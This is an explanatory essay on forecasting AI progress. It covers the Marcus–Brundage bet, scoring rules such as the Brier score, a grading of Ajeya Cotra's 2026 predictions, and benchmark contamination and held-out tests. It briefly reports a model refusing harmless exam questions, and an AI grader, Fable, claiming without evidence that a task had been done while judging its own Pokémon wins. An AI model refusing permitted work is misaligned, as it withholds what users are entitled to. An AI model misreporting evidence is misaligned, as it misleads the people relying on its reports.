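| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. An optimist who predicted that AI would "solve" these questions and a sceptic who predicted that it wouldn't could both claim to be right by citing different measures.

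Nobody can calculate the second column from the first. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were scattered at random, it would get all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). The real figure is much higher because its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model missed on all six tries, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. A test that repeats one question many times can therefore miss a variant on which the model always fails.

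The amount of "thinking" a model does before it answers also changes its consistency. On mathematics and step-by-step procedures, Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 answers right in 97.5% of the families at high effort and 55.1% at low effort. The extra thinking hardly helped on vision questions. The scoring of refusals also affects results. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of its attempts, and counting those as correct would have raised its score from 63.0% to 67.4%. Kelly and colleagues count a refusal as a failure, which seems right for harmless questions, but a forecaster needs to know the rule beforehand.

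These scores don't show how often AI fails at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one model from an earlier panel had got it wrong, and they chose the variants in a similar way. Four people answered each original question, and the researchers kept only the questions that at least three of them solved. Individual answers to those questions were right 90.8% of the time. The exam is good evidence that models are inconsistent, but it can't show that people are more consistent, because no one checked whether the same person would be right four times in a row.

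On long tasks, the size of the task largely determines the success rate. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors build up inside a model until they push it towards a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two parameters, which they fit to each model and prompt. One, r, reflects the rate of small errors. The other, q, is roughly the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, the formula reduces to

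accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0001, a model gets 98% of tasks of length 50 right, 63% at length 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of a Tower of Hanoi solution, so a fall like this would take only three disks. On a graph it would look as if the model had suddenly lost the ability to reason.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight kinds of task with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted many of the results very well, deviated systematically in some cases and failed completely in one. They offer the formula as an alternative to the "collapse" that Shojaee and colleagues describe.

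Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They reasoned that a model with a genuine algorithm should get worse gradually, and that an abrupt collapse would suggest pattern matching. When they ran six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle, they again found sharp drops in accuracy, often of more than 50%.

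An abrupt drop in accuracy is a poor test of whether a model is reasoning because, as Utsho and colleagues themselves note, small errors compound quickly over a long solution. A system that follows the correct algorithm but gets one move in a thousand wrong would finish seven disks 88% of the time and twelve disks only 2% of the time, so its accuracy would also drop abruptly. The drops are real, and anyone who had predicted them would still deserve credit.

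A constant error rate doesn't explain everything either. It gives no reason to expect that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would make its first mistake before move 50 with twelve disks when it got past move 100 with ten.

Marcus and Brundage use the word "reliably" for novels and computer programs without saying how often a system must succeed. For legal briefs, they allow no invented cases but don't say how many briefs to test. A system that invents one case in every thousand briefs would probably pass a test of ten briefs and fail a test of ten thousand.

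### The date and the judge

The bet's deadline is the end of 2027, and the judges may then take months to decide. Because the bet is about what is feasible by that date, a demonstration in early 2028 could still help Brundage if it used a system that existed in December 2027.

Marcus and Brundage choose the panel of judges by mutual agreement. The judges have broad discretion and may consult anyone. Discretion is useful when something unforeseen happens, and because no set of rules could define a Pulitzer-calibre novel. But it also means that two people could agree exactly about what AI will be able to do in 2027 and still disagree about who will win the bet, because they expect the judges to rule differently.

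A computer program can judge puzzle solutions, although programs make mistakes too. Utsho and colleagues used one for Checker Jumping, where a piece may jump only over a piece of the opposite colour, but the version they published accepts jumps over either colour. Kelly and colleagues used a language model to mark the answers to their exam and another to check the ones marked wrong. The second model flagged about 3% of those as possibly correct. Even such a small error rate could decide a prediction with a threshold of 99%.

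As of December 2026, the bet is still open, with a year to go. On 2 September, Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus had earlier predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

Marcus, who is one side of the bet, presents the count of zero as an impression rather than a test result. That count may be defensible if a single invented detail is enough to fail a task. But people also misremember novels and miss plot twists, so a judge who required only the performance of an attentive adult might well give a higher count. Neither count is clearly wrong until the panel decides how many errors it will tolerate.

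### What the odds reveal

Brundage stands to lose $20,000 and to win $2,000. If p is the probability that AI can do at least eight of the tasks, Brundage's average gain is

2,000p − 20,000(1 − p).

Brundage breaks even on average when p is 10/11, or about 91%, and loses on average when it is lower. If the ten tasks were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would need a probability of about 89% for him to break even, including the Nobel-calibre discoveries. The outcomes are actually related, because a better model would probably raise the chance of success on several tasks at once.

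The odds reveal much less about Marcus's beliefs, because he should accept them as long as he thinks Brundage's chance of winning is below 91%. Even someone who put that chance at 80% would expect to gain by taking Marcus's side. Marcus and Brundage added a note to the bet asking readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

Both have also made an unusual pledge to donate the stated amounts whoever wins, so the bet only decides who chooses the charities. Brundage would direct $22,000 after a win and nothing after a loss, compared with $20,000 if there were no bet. He still breaks even at a 10/11 chance of winning. But the stakes are lower than they look, because neither has much to lose except reputation if each approves of the other's charity.

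Other forecasters were far less confident than Brundage. In early 2025, 54 forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus together gave him a 17% chance in the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. At that probability, Brundage would lose about $16,000 on average. The same page showed a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030, and a 90% chance that it would be able to convert arbitrary proofs. Those questions had a later deadline than the bet, but the forecasts suggest that forecasters doubted the bet as a whole much more than some of its parts.

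### Rewriting "language models cannot plan"

Like the claim that language models cannot reason, the long-standing claim that they cannot plan is weak because it doesn't say what would count as planning. Shojaee and colleagues cite a 2022 paper, *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*, and a 2024 follow-up, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, where "LRMs" are reasoning models. They note that the follow-up found significant improvements.

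Blocks World is a sensible place to start. If the table has room for every block, a player can solve any problem by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the required stacks. With 20 blocks this takes fewer than 40 moves, or about 400 tokens by Lawsen's estimate, so nobody can blame a failure on the output limit. But this method requires very little planning, so the prediction should specify that the model must give the shortest solution, which an ordinary search program can find for a puzzle of this size.

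The prediction should also require consistency, which the family measure from *Humanity's First Exam* can test. If a model must get all 16 answers right on 90% of the problems, and its errors are independent, it needs to be right about 99.3% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 right in 98.3% of the exam's families on mathematics and step-by-step procedures. Those questions were much shorter than a 20-block puzzle, so the result is only a hint, but a sceptic who makes this prediction could easily be wrong.

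Some sceptics will object that stacking blocks is not what they mean by planning. They can substitute another task, such as organising a conference, as long as they give the same details. For Blocks World, a complete version might read:

> There is a 90% probability that no language model on public sale by 31 December 2027 will pass the following test. In January 2028, a published program draws 50 random Blocks World problems, each with 20 blocks and room on the table for all of them. It writes every problem in four versions that differ only in the names of the blocks and the order of the sentences. The model attempts each version four times, in separate conversations, with no tools or human help. The model's supporters write one prompt in advance for all attempts, and the model may use up to 100,000 tokens per attempt. An answer is correct if every move is legal, the blocks end up in the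 right places and no shorter solution exists. Refusals and unfinished answers count as wrong. The model passes if all 16 answers are correct on at least 45 of the 50 problems. A referee whom both sides accept tests up to five models that the supporters choose, scores the answers with a program that both sides have tried on right and wrong solutions, and publishes the result by the end of February 2028.

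## How are predictions scored?

The Blocks World prediction gives a 90% probability that no language model will pass the test. If a model does pass, the forecaster favored the wrong outcome, but even well-judged 90% forecasts do that about one time in ten. If no model passes, someone who said 60% also favored the right outcome. A single result can't show which of them judged the chances better. Forecasters therefore use a *scoring rule*, a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score, and average the scores over many questions.

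### The Brier score

The best-known scoring rule is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Brier's worry was that weather forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast would earn a good mark than to work out the weather. He wanted a rule that gave them no reason to announce anything other than what they expected. (His original formula counts the error for "rain" and the error for "no rain" separately, so its values are twice as large as today's.)

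A few lines of algebra show that the rule works. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but announces q. The score the forecaster expects is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term depends only on the belief, and (q − p)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the expected score is lowest when forecasters announce their actual belief. Someone who believes 80% expects a score of 0.16 from announcing 80%, 0.17 from announcing 90% and 0.20 from announcing 100%. Statisticians call a rule with this property *strictly proper*.

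Simpler scoring rules can reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. The teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that if the penalty is the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, forecasters do best by announcing 100% for anything more likely than not and 0% for anything less likely. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely would expect a penalty of 0.32 for saying 80% and only 0.20 for saying 100%.

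### The logarithmic score

Metaculus bases its scores on another strictly proper rule, the *logarithmic score*. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines it as the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. An 80% forecast scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it doesn't. Higher is better, and the best possible score is zero. Statisticians also use scores for which lower is better, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes, so readers need to know which convention a table of scores uses.

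The two rules differ most in how they punish confident mistakes.

| Probability given to an event that didn't happen | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.810 | −2.3 |
| 99% | 0.980 | −4.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | −6.9 |
| 100% | 1 | minus infinity |

When a forecast is wrong, having raised it from 99% to 99.9% adds almost nothing to the penalty under the Brier score but a lot under the logarithmic score. A forecaster who was certain and wrong receives an infinite logarithmic penalty, which no later forecasts can offset. Metaculus avoids infinite penalties by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. It prefers logarithmic scores because it wants good forecasts of rare events with large consequences, where the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% chance matters a great deal.

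### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Brier reports 85 rain forecasts that failed this test. It rained only half the time when the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, and 7% of the time when they put it below 20%.

Those forecasts were overconfident but still useful, because rain was about seven times as likely after a high forecast as after a low one. This ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones is called *discrimination*, and calibration is of little use without it. For example, someone who says "30%" every morning in a town where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

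The Brier score combines the two. If forecasts are grouped by stated probability, then

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

For each group of forecasts with the same stated probability, the calibration error is the squared gap between that probability and the share of the group's events that happened, averaged over all forecasts. Discrimination is the squared gap between each group's share and the overall share, averaged in the same way. Uncertainty is the overall share multiplied by one minus itself. It measures how hard the questions were, and the forecaster cannot affect it.

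Poor calibration is the easier problem to fix. A formula fitted to past results can move overconfident probabilities towards 50%, or underconfident ones away from it. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one such adjustment improved the score of a set of AI-generated forecasts from 0.0999 to 0.0934. These adjustments don't help a forecaster who gives everything the same probability.

### Baselines and safe predictions

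A score means little without a baseline. A forecaster who knows nothing can say 50% every time and score exactly 0.25 whatever happens, so anyone who scores worse than 0.25 would have done better to do the same. But 0.25 is easy to beat when most of the answers are "no". Brier worked through ten real forecasts of rain, and it rained three times. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21 on today's scale. The actual forecasts scored 0.095, which is 55% lower.

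That percentage is called a *skill score*. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) warns that skill scores are generally not proper, even when the scoring rule behind them is, so forecasters can gain by hedging, though the gain becomes negligible over many independent forecasts. It also warns against comparing scores from different sets of questions, because some things are easier to predict than others.

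Weather forecasters can take their baseline from decades of records, but nobody has a comparable record of how often AI goes from failing a task to mastering it within a year. The usual substitute baselines are a 50% probability, an extrapolated trend or other people's forecasts. Metaculus publishes one score measured against 50% and another against everyone else who answered the same question.

A raw hit rate, the share of predictions that came true, is much easier to inflate. Anyone can reach 100% by predicting that AI companies will release new models this year and that some of the models will make mistakes. Selecting bold predictions instead lowers the rate. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest" public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September, only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at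 the International Mathematical Olympiad was a hit. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The 20% hit rate is some evidence of how loud predictions fare, but it can't be compared with the record of someone who chose more cautious ones.

Hit rates also don't account for confidence, since a forecaster who said 51% gets the same credit as one who said 99%. Many public records of AI predictions can only be scored by hit rate. Marcus grades his own yearly predictions largely as right or wrong, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks attaches labels such as "not earlier than" a given year. Such predictions can be proven wrong, but they lack the probabilities needed to calculate a Brier score.

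### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts

In December 2024, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who now works at METR, answered a survey asking for predictions about AI in 2025. She later reviewed her answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence and found that she had expected too much progress on almost every benchmark and far too little revenue. She had forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together be earning about $17 billion a year by December 2025, but they were earning about $30 billion. The median forecaster had said $16 billion. Cotra still came third out of 421 forecasters, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

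In the same post, from January 2026, Cotra listed five tasks that she was about 80% sure AI would be able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. She graded all ten on 13 August. The table counts the visual novel as done and the short video as not yet done, and leaves the two unclear items open.

| Task | Forecast | Status in August 2026 | Squared error |
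|---|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Done | 0.04 |
| Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | 80% | Unclear | 0.04 or 0.64 |
| Make a coherent four-minute video from a one-paragraph prompt | 80% | Not yet | 0.64 |
| Make a passable two-hour visual novel, a simple choose-your-own-adventure game | 80% | Probably done | 0.04 |
| Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 IMO | 80% | Done | 0.04 |
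| Win at the new game Slay the Spire 2 about as often as a top player | 20% | Not yet | 0.04 |
| Organise a wedding with 100 guests | 20% | Not yet | 0.04 |
| Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | 20% | Not yet | 0.04 |
| Make a ten-hour text adventure, or a visual novel, as good as named favourites | 20% | Not yet | 0.04 |
| Write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue could publish | 20% | Unclear | 0.04 or 0.64 |

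The squared errors on the eight settled items add up to 0.92. The other two items will add between 0.08 and 1.28, so the provisional Brier score, averaged over all ten items, lies between 0.10 and 0.22.

| Party | Paper | Done, of the 80% items | Done, of the 20% items | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Done | Not done | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
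| Done | Done | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Not done | Not done | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Not done | Done | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

All four gradings beat the 0.25 Brier score from always predicting 50%, though the last one only barely. The best and worst rows have the same calibration error, but their scores differ because in the best row, the predictions Cotra thought likely came true far more often than the ones she thought unlikely. That difference is much smaller in the worst row.

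How the visual novel is judged affects the score as much as either unclear item does. The online store Steam sells visual novels that their makers advertise as almost entirely AI-made, but Cotra suspects that most of them took more human work than a one-paragraph prompt. She still counts the task as probably done because she thinks a good harness would manage it. A stricter judge who required a demonstration would add 0.06 to every score in the table. The worst case would then be 0.28, which is worse than the score for predicting 50% every time.

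The August grades are also lopsided, because only the "not yet" grades can change, which they can do until 31 December. The score will fall by 0.06 if someone produces the four-minute video in time, and rise by 0.06 for each harder task that AI manages. Metaculus corrects for a similar imbalance in questions such as "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?", which can resolve early only as a yes. Forecasters could exploit this by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later, so Metaculus gives a score of zero for the time left after an early resolution.

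Including easy questions would have made Cotra's score look better. Her January post also gave four extreme events a low chance of happening by the end of 2026, from 10% for the near-full automation of AI research to 0.5% for an irreversible loss of control over AI. If none of them happens, including them would improve the range for her score from 0.10–0.22 to 0.07–0.16, though her judgement about the other ten tasks would be no better. She had good reasons to publish those four numbers, but anyone comparing forecasters should check that they answered the same questions.

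The Brier score also doesn't show the direction of the errors. In her summary, Cotra says that mathematics went much faster than she expected, games somewhat faster, and logistics and video roughly as expected. Overall, she thinks AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. She adds that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

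### When the outcome is unclear

The outcome of the birthday party prediction is unclear partly because Cotra forecast what AI would be *able* to do. Each part of the job seems to be within reach, but she hadn't seen an AI system do all of it. Doing so may also take more preparation and money than anyone wants to spend on a child's party. In her January post, she said that for tasks too expensive to test, she would rely on the judgement of friends who understand current AI well. That is better than having no judge, but she didn't name the friends or say what would happen if they disagreed.

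People who make bets often discover gaps in the terms only when the money is due. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for less than $100. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what counted as "regularly", as selling or even as a restaurant, and an arbiter had to decide. Appointing the arbiter at the start is easier. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* includes a check on whether the decision rests solely with the site's administrators or with an outside third party.

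Forecasters can also agree on a source, such as an official leaderboard, but the rules need to specify which version of its figures counts, because sources revise their data. Epoch AI first gave 66.3% as the best 2025 result on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, and later corrected it to 72.6%. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, a collection of past rulings on a real-money prediction market, includes a dispute in which somebody relied on a figure that was accurate at the time, but the source routinely updated its data shortly after publication.

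Even a stable source may be too imprecise to score a forecast. In January, Cotra forecast METR's *time horizon* for the best AI, which is the time a human expert would need for software tasks at which the AI succeeds half the time. Her median for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 60% chance of a figure between 15 and about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than Cotra's 60% range. Her revised guess, published in Planned Obsolescence, was more than 100 hours, with a warning that METR might struggle to build tasks long enough to measure it. When a forecaster revises a prediction, a fair record includes both forecasts. Metaculus weights each forecast by how long it stood.

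Some questions have no fair answer, and Metaculus does not score them. It calls a question "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, and "annulled" if the facts are clear but one of the question's assumptions has failed. The 2025 survey included a question of the second kind. It asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion, but OpenAI then removed persuasion from its framework.

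Voiding a question can do harm, because it cancels the reward of anyone who read the rules carefully. In *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a discussion on the play-money prediction site Manifold, one participant treats a trader's demand to void a market as a strong sign that it should not be voided. A forecaster who can void awkward questions after the fact can also greatly influence the score. If the birthday party and the paper were left out of Cotra's list, for example, the other eight items would score 0.115, close to the best case.

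A grader can also give partial credit. If both unclear items count as half done, with an outcome of 0.5, each squared error is 0.09 and Cotra's score is 0.11. If the grader instead averages the scores each item would get as "done" and as "not done", her score is 0.16. The two methods always rank forecasters in the same order, because their scores differ by the same amount whatever the forecasts. But a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.20 under the first method, not the usual 0.25, so comparing Cotra's 0.11 with 0.25 would overstate her accuracy.

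The forecast about the paper was hard to score because its wording and its intent led to different verdicts. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, with computer-checked proofs. Cotra was ready to call the forecast beaten until several people told her that the agents couldn't explain their work well enough to write the paper themselves. She concluded that the result was ambiguous but "beaten in spirit", since she had mostly been thinking of the mathematics.

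A sensible rule is to follow a prediction's wording unless it is unclear, and then to follow what the author intended. Cotra's forecast clearly required AI to write a paper from scratch, so it should count as not done until someone shows that AI can do the writing too. Polymarket applies a looser rule, giving priority to the written criteria but also considering the spirit and intent of the market when it was created.

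### Grading your own predictions

People who grade their own predictions know what they meant, but they also have a stake in the result. Cotra's grading shows no obvious bias, since her generous reading of the visual novel helps her score and her reading of the paper "in spirit" hurts it. The original wording of a prediction should still stay on record, as a small discrepancy in her Slay the Spire forecast shows. The January version referred to a top player, but when Cotra quoted it in August, it referred to a top player who had been playing for 50 hours, which is an easier standard. The change doesn't affect the grade, because the agents she describes won none of their 21 games at the game's third-lowest difficulty level.

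The AI Futures Project's scenario "AI 2027" was harder to score because it gave few probabilities. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimates that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. This is more informative than a verdict of right or wrong, but it depends on the starting point. The team had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025. Its estimate for late 2025 was therefore close to the scenario's starting value, and this part of the forecast got a poor grade. The team says the grade is arguably too harsh, because AI did become more useful over the year.

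Cotra delegated much of her grading to two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. Fable judged that the birthday party had probably happened without anyone documenting it, but Sol judged that it probably hadn't happened. Fable also judged at first that AI had already made the four-minute video, but when Cotra asked for specific examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. AI graders, like human ones, should have to produce their evidence. Fable also had an unusual conflict of interest, since its own Pokémon victories were among those that counted towards the forecast.

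### What a bet or a market price reveals

A bet implies a probability even if nobody states one. Someone who risks $a to win $b breaks even on average when the chance of winning is a/(a + b). The odds in Brundage's bet against Marcus put that break-even chance at 91%. On a prediction market, a share might cost 30 cents and pay $1 if the event happens. Traders who think the chance is above 30% can expect to profit by buying the share, and those who think it is lower can expect to profit by selling.

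A bet therefore shows only which side of a threshold someone is on, and sometimes not even that. Most people dislike risk. Someone with $10,000 who values each doubling of wealth equally, a common way to model this, should refuse to bet $5,000 at even odds unless the chance of winning is above 63%. Publicity can encourage people to bet, because a bet that loses money on average may still be good advertising. Some people also bet as insurance. A translator who fears losing work to AI might bet that AI will improve quickly while hoping that it won't.

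Long delays distort prices too. If money can earn 5% a year elsewhere, a share that is certain to pay $1 in five years is worth only about 78 cents today, so a price that looks like a 78% chance might mean that traders are certain. When a reader offered Cotra a bet of up to $10,000 against fast AI progress, he asked for terms that would suit them both, since he could invest his money and she could borrow. The terms matter because someone who expects AI to upend the economy within a few years may prefer a loan now to winnings later. Nobody could collect on a bet that AI will wipe out humanity.

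A market's price also reflects how traders expect the judge to rule. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* describes a market on the exchange Kalshi where many traders lost real money in a dispute over how it should resolve. Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* put a 62% chance on a "mainstream narrative shift" from thinking the hype might blow over to accepting AI as the next big thing. Some of the remaining 38% presumably reflects doubt about what the market's creator will count as mainstream.

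Metaculus avoids several of these problems by asking forecasters directly for probabilities and scoring their answers. Forecasters don't have to tie up money, but they also face no financial loss for careless predictions.

### How much ten forecasts can show

Ten forecasts are too few to distinguish a good forecaster from a lucky one. If Cotra's probabilities were exactly right and the ten outcomes were independent, she would have three or more misses, scoring 0.22 or worse, about 32% of the time. She would have at most one miss, scoring 0.10 or better, about 38% of the time. So none of the gradings in the table above would be surprising for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. But a much weaker forecaster, whose 80% and 20% calls went the right way only 60% of the time, would also have three or fewer misses about 38% of the time. It takes close to a hundred independent forecasts to show with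 reasonable confidence that events given a 70% probability really happen 60% of the time.

The ten outcomes aren't independent either. An AI system that could make a convincing festival film could almost certainly make a coherent four-minute video, and Cotra says she set those two thresholds too close together. All ten tasks also depend on how quickly AI improves. The score would have been 0.34 whether AI had progressed fast enough to do everything on the list or progress had stalled completely. In either case, one mistake about the pace of progress would have produced five large errors.

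The same caution applies to Cotra's third place in the 2025 survey. After the persuasion question dropped out, ten questions remained, and five were about benchmarks whose scores tend to rise together. With 421 people answering, luck alone could have put somebody near the top. Another high place in the 2026 survey would be much stronger evidence of skill.

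## Why are test questions kept secret, and does it work?

A forecaster who words a prediction carefully can still lose unfairly if the model's training data contains test questions or answers, a problem called *contamination*. To prevent it, testers use a *held-out test set*, questions that they keep from developers and out of training data.

### How questions leak

Developers train language models on enormous collections of web pages. When researchers publish a benchmark online, the programs that collect those pages will find it. Copies then spread because papers quote sample questions, programmers upload the whole file with their own code, and people on forums argue about the answers.

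Most developers try to filter test questions out of the training data, typically by searching for long runs of matching words. Suppose a test asks, "A farmer packs 12 eggs into each of 7 boxes and then breaks 5 of them. How many are left?" This kind of filter would find exact copies but miss a French translation or a rewording such as "Maria filled seven cartons with a dozen eggs apiece but dropped five", and a model could learn from either that the answer is 79. A filter that compared meanings would catch more of these, but it would also remove many harmless arithmetic problems about eggs.

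A hidden test can leak through its scores even if nobody sees a question. Suppose someone enters a program in a visual puzzle competition, then changes only how it treats symmetrical shapes and enters it again. If the new version solves one more puzzle, the entrant has learned that symmetry matters in at least one hidden puzzle, and can try another change the next day.

Luck also affects the scores. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the organisers of one series of competitions reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden puzzles. If 10,000 programs each had a 20% chance of solving any puzzle, the best would probably solve at least 36 by luck. Real entries are often variations on one another, so the true effect would be smaller, but an entrant who keeps the highest-scoring version is still partly selecting for luck.

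### Measuring contamination with new questions

The most direct way to look for contamination is to write new questions that match an old test and see whether models do worse on them. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. They commissioned about 1,000 new problems of the same style and complexity, called GSM1k.

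Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and several families of models did worse at almost every size. With about 1,000 problems in each set and an accuracy of 80%, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 3.5 points. The new problems might have been slightly harder, so Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of memorisation. They calculated how likely each model was to generate the text of GSM8K problems, and those more likely to do so tended to have larger gaps. The relationship was moderate (r² = 0.36), so memorisation probably explains only part of the difference.

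Changing the numbers in old questions takes less work than writing new ones. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) did this with GSM8K and counted logical errors separately from arithmetic errors. After small changes to the numbers, Gemma 2 2B made logical errors 6 percentage points more often, and Mistral 7B 4 points more often. For GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B, the increase was about one point. Two other models made logical errors 2 points less often on the changed questions, which suggests that differences of a point or two mean very little.

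*DCR* (2025) instead estimates how contaminated a model is and reduces its score in proportion. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the estimate was 36.1%, so the adjusted score is 59.5% × (1 − 0.361) = 38.0%, even though changing the numbers in the questions barely affected this model's score. The changed-number test is better evidence of whether a model is just recalling answers, because it measures the loss directly, while *DCR* assumes that exposure to a benchmark inflates the score proportionally. However, new numbers wouldn't reveal whether a model had memorised how to solve a type of question.

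*ConStat* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of contamination. Some models do worse when questions are reworded, while others handle rewording but do worse on new questions of the same kind.

### Ways to keep a test secret

Many benchmarks divide their questions into sets with different levels of secrecy. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the competitions mentioned above, publishes one set for practice. It tests commercial models on a *semi-private* set, whose questions it has to send to the companies' computers, and lets only a few trusted parties see a *private* set. Outsiders have to trust the foundation with both hidden sets, and the AI companies with the semi-private one. In 2025, ARC Prize changed the rules so that scores would not leak information about the private set. Entrants now see their scores on the semi-private set during the competition, and the foundation scores them on the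 private set once, at the end.

Testers can also replace their questions on a schedule. A developer can't have trained a model on questions written after its training ended, so there is no need to take the developer's word for it. Readers still have to trust the testers to keep the difficulty steady, since a drop in scores could just mean that the new questions are harder.

A tester can prove that the answers existed before the test without revealing them early. A *hash function* is a program that turns any file into a short string of characters, called a hash. With a good hash function, changing one comma in the file gives a completely different hash, and there is no publicly known practical way to recover the file from its hash or to construct another file with the same hash. The tester publishes the hash of the answer file before the test and the file itself afterwards, and anyone can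 check that they match.

A hash doesn't keep a file secret if the contents are easy to guess. If the file contains only a whole number below a million, anyone can hash all million possibilities and find the one that matches, so a careful tester adds a long random string before hashing. A dishonest tester could also publish hashes of twenty different sets of answers and later reveal whichever set is convenient. And a hash can't show that the answers are correct, or that the tester didn't share them. Encryption works similarly, but the tester publishes the encrypted file first and the key later, as First Proof did with the solutions to its problems.

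Testing a commercial model usually exposes the questions to its developer. ARC Prize therefore requires companies to agree to keep none of the data, and it doesn't let models search the web, because a search could leak a puzzle. Outsiders can't check whether a company has deleted the data. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it required every user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms, so keeping the puzzles secret meant the public didn't get an independent result for a leading model.

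If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), testers can run it without using the developer's servers. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers for data security. The connection failed so often that Epoch AI used a random sample of 100 problems for part of the test, which made the score less precise.

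### ARC-AGI: three versions in seven years

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet published the puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles should not help.

The 100 private puzzles stayed the same through four competitions, and they had other problems too. In 2020 the best entry solved 20% of them, but *ARC Prize 2024* found that the teams had collectively solved 49%, all with some form of brute-force search. About half the private set was therefore a poor test of intelligence. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) adds that the public puzzles had generally turned out easier than the private ones, which made scores on the two sets hard to compare.

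Language models improved only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, which exist for that purpose.

| Version | Hidden tasks | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 100 private, plus a later semi-private set | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
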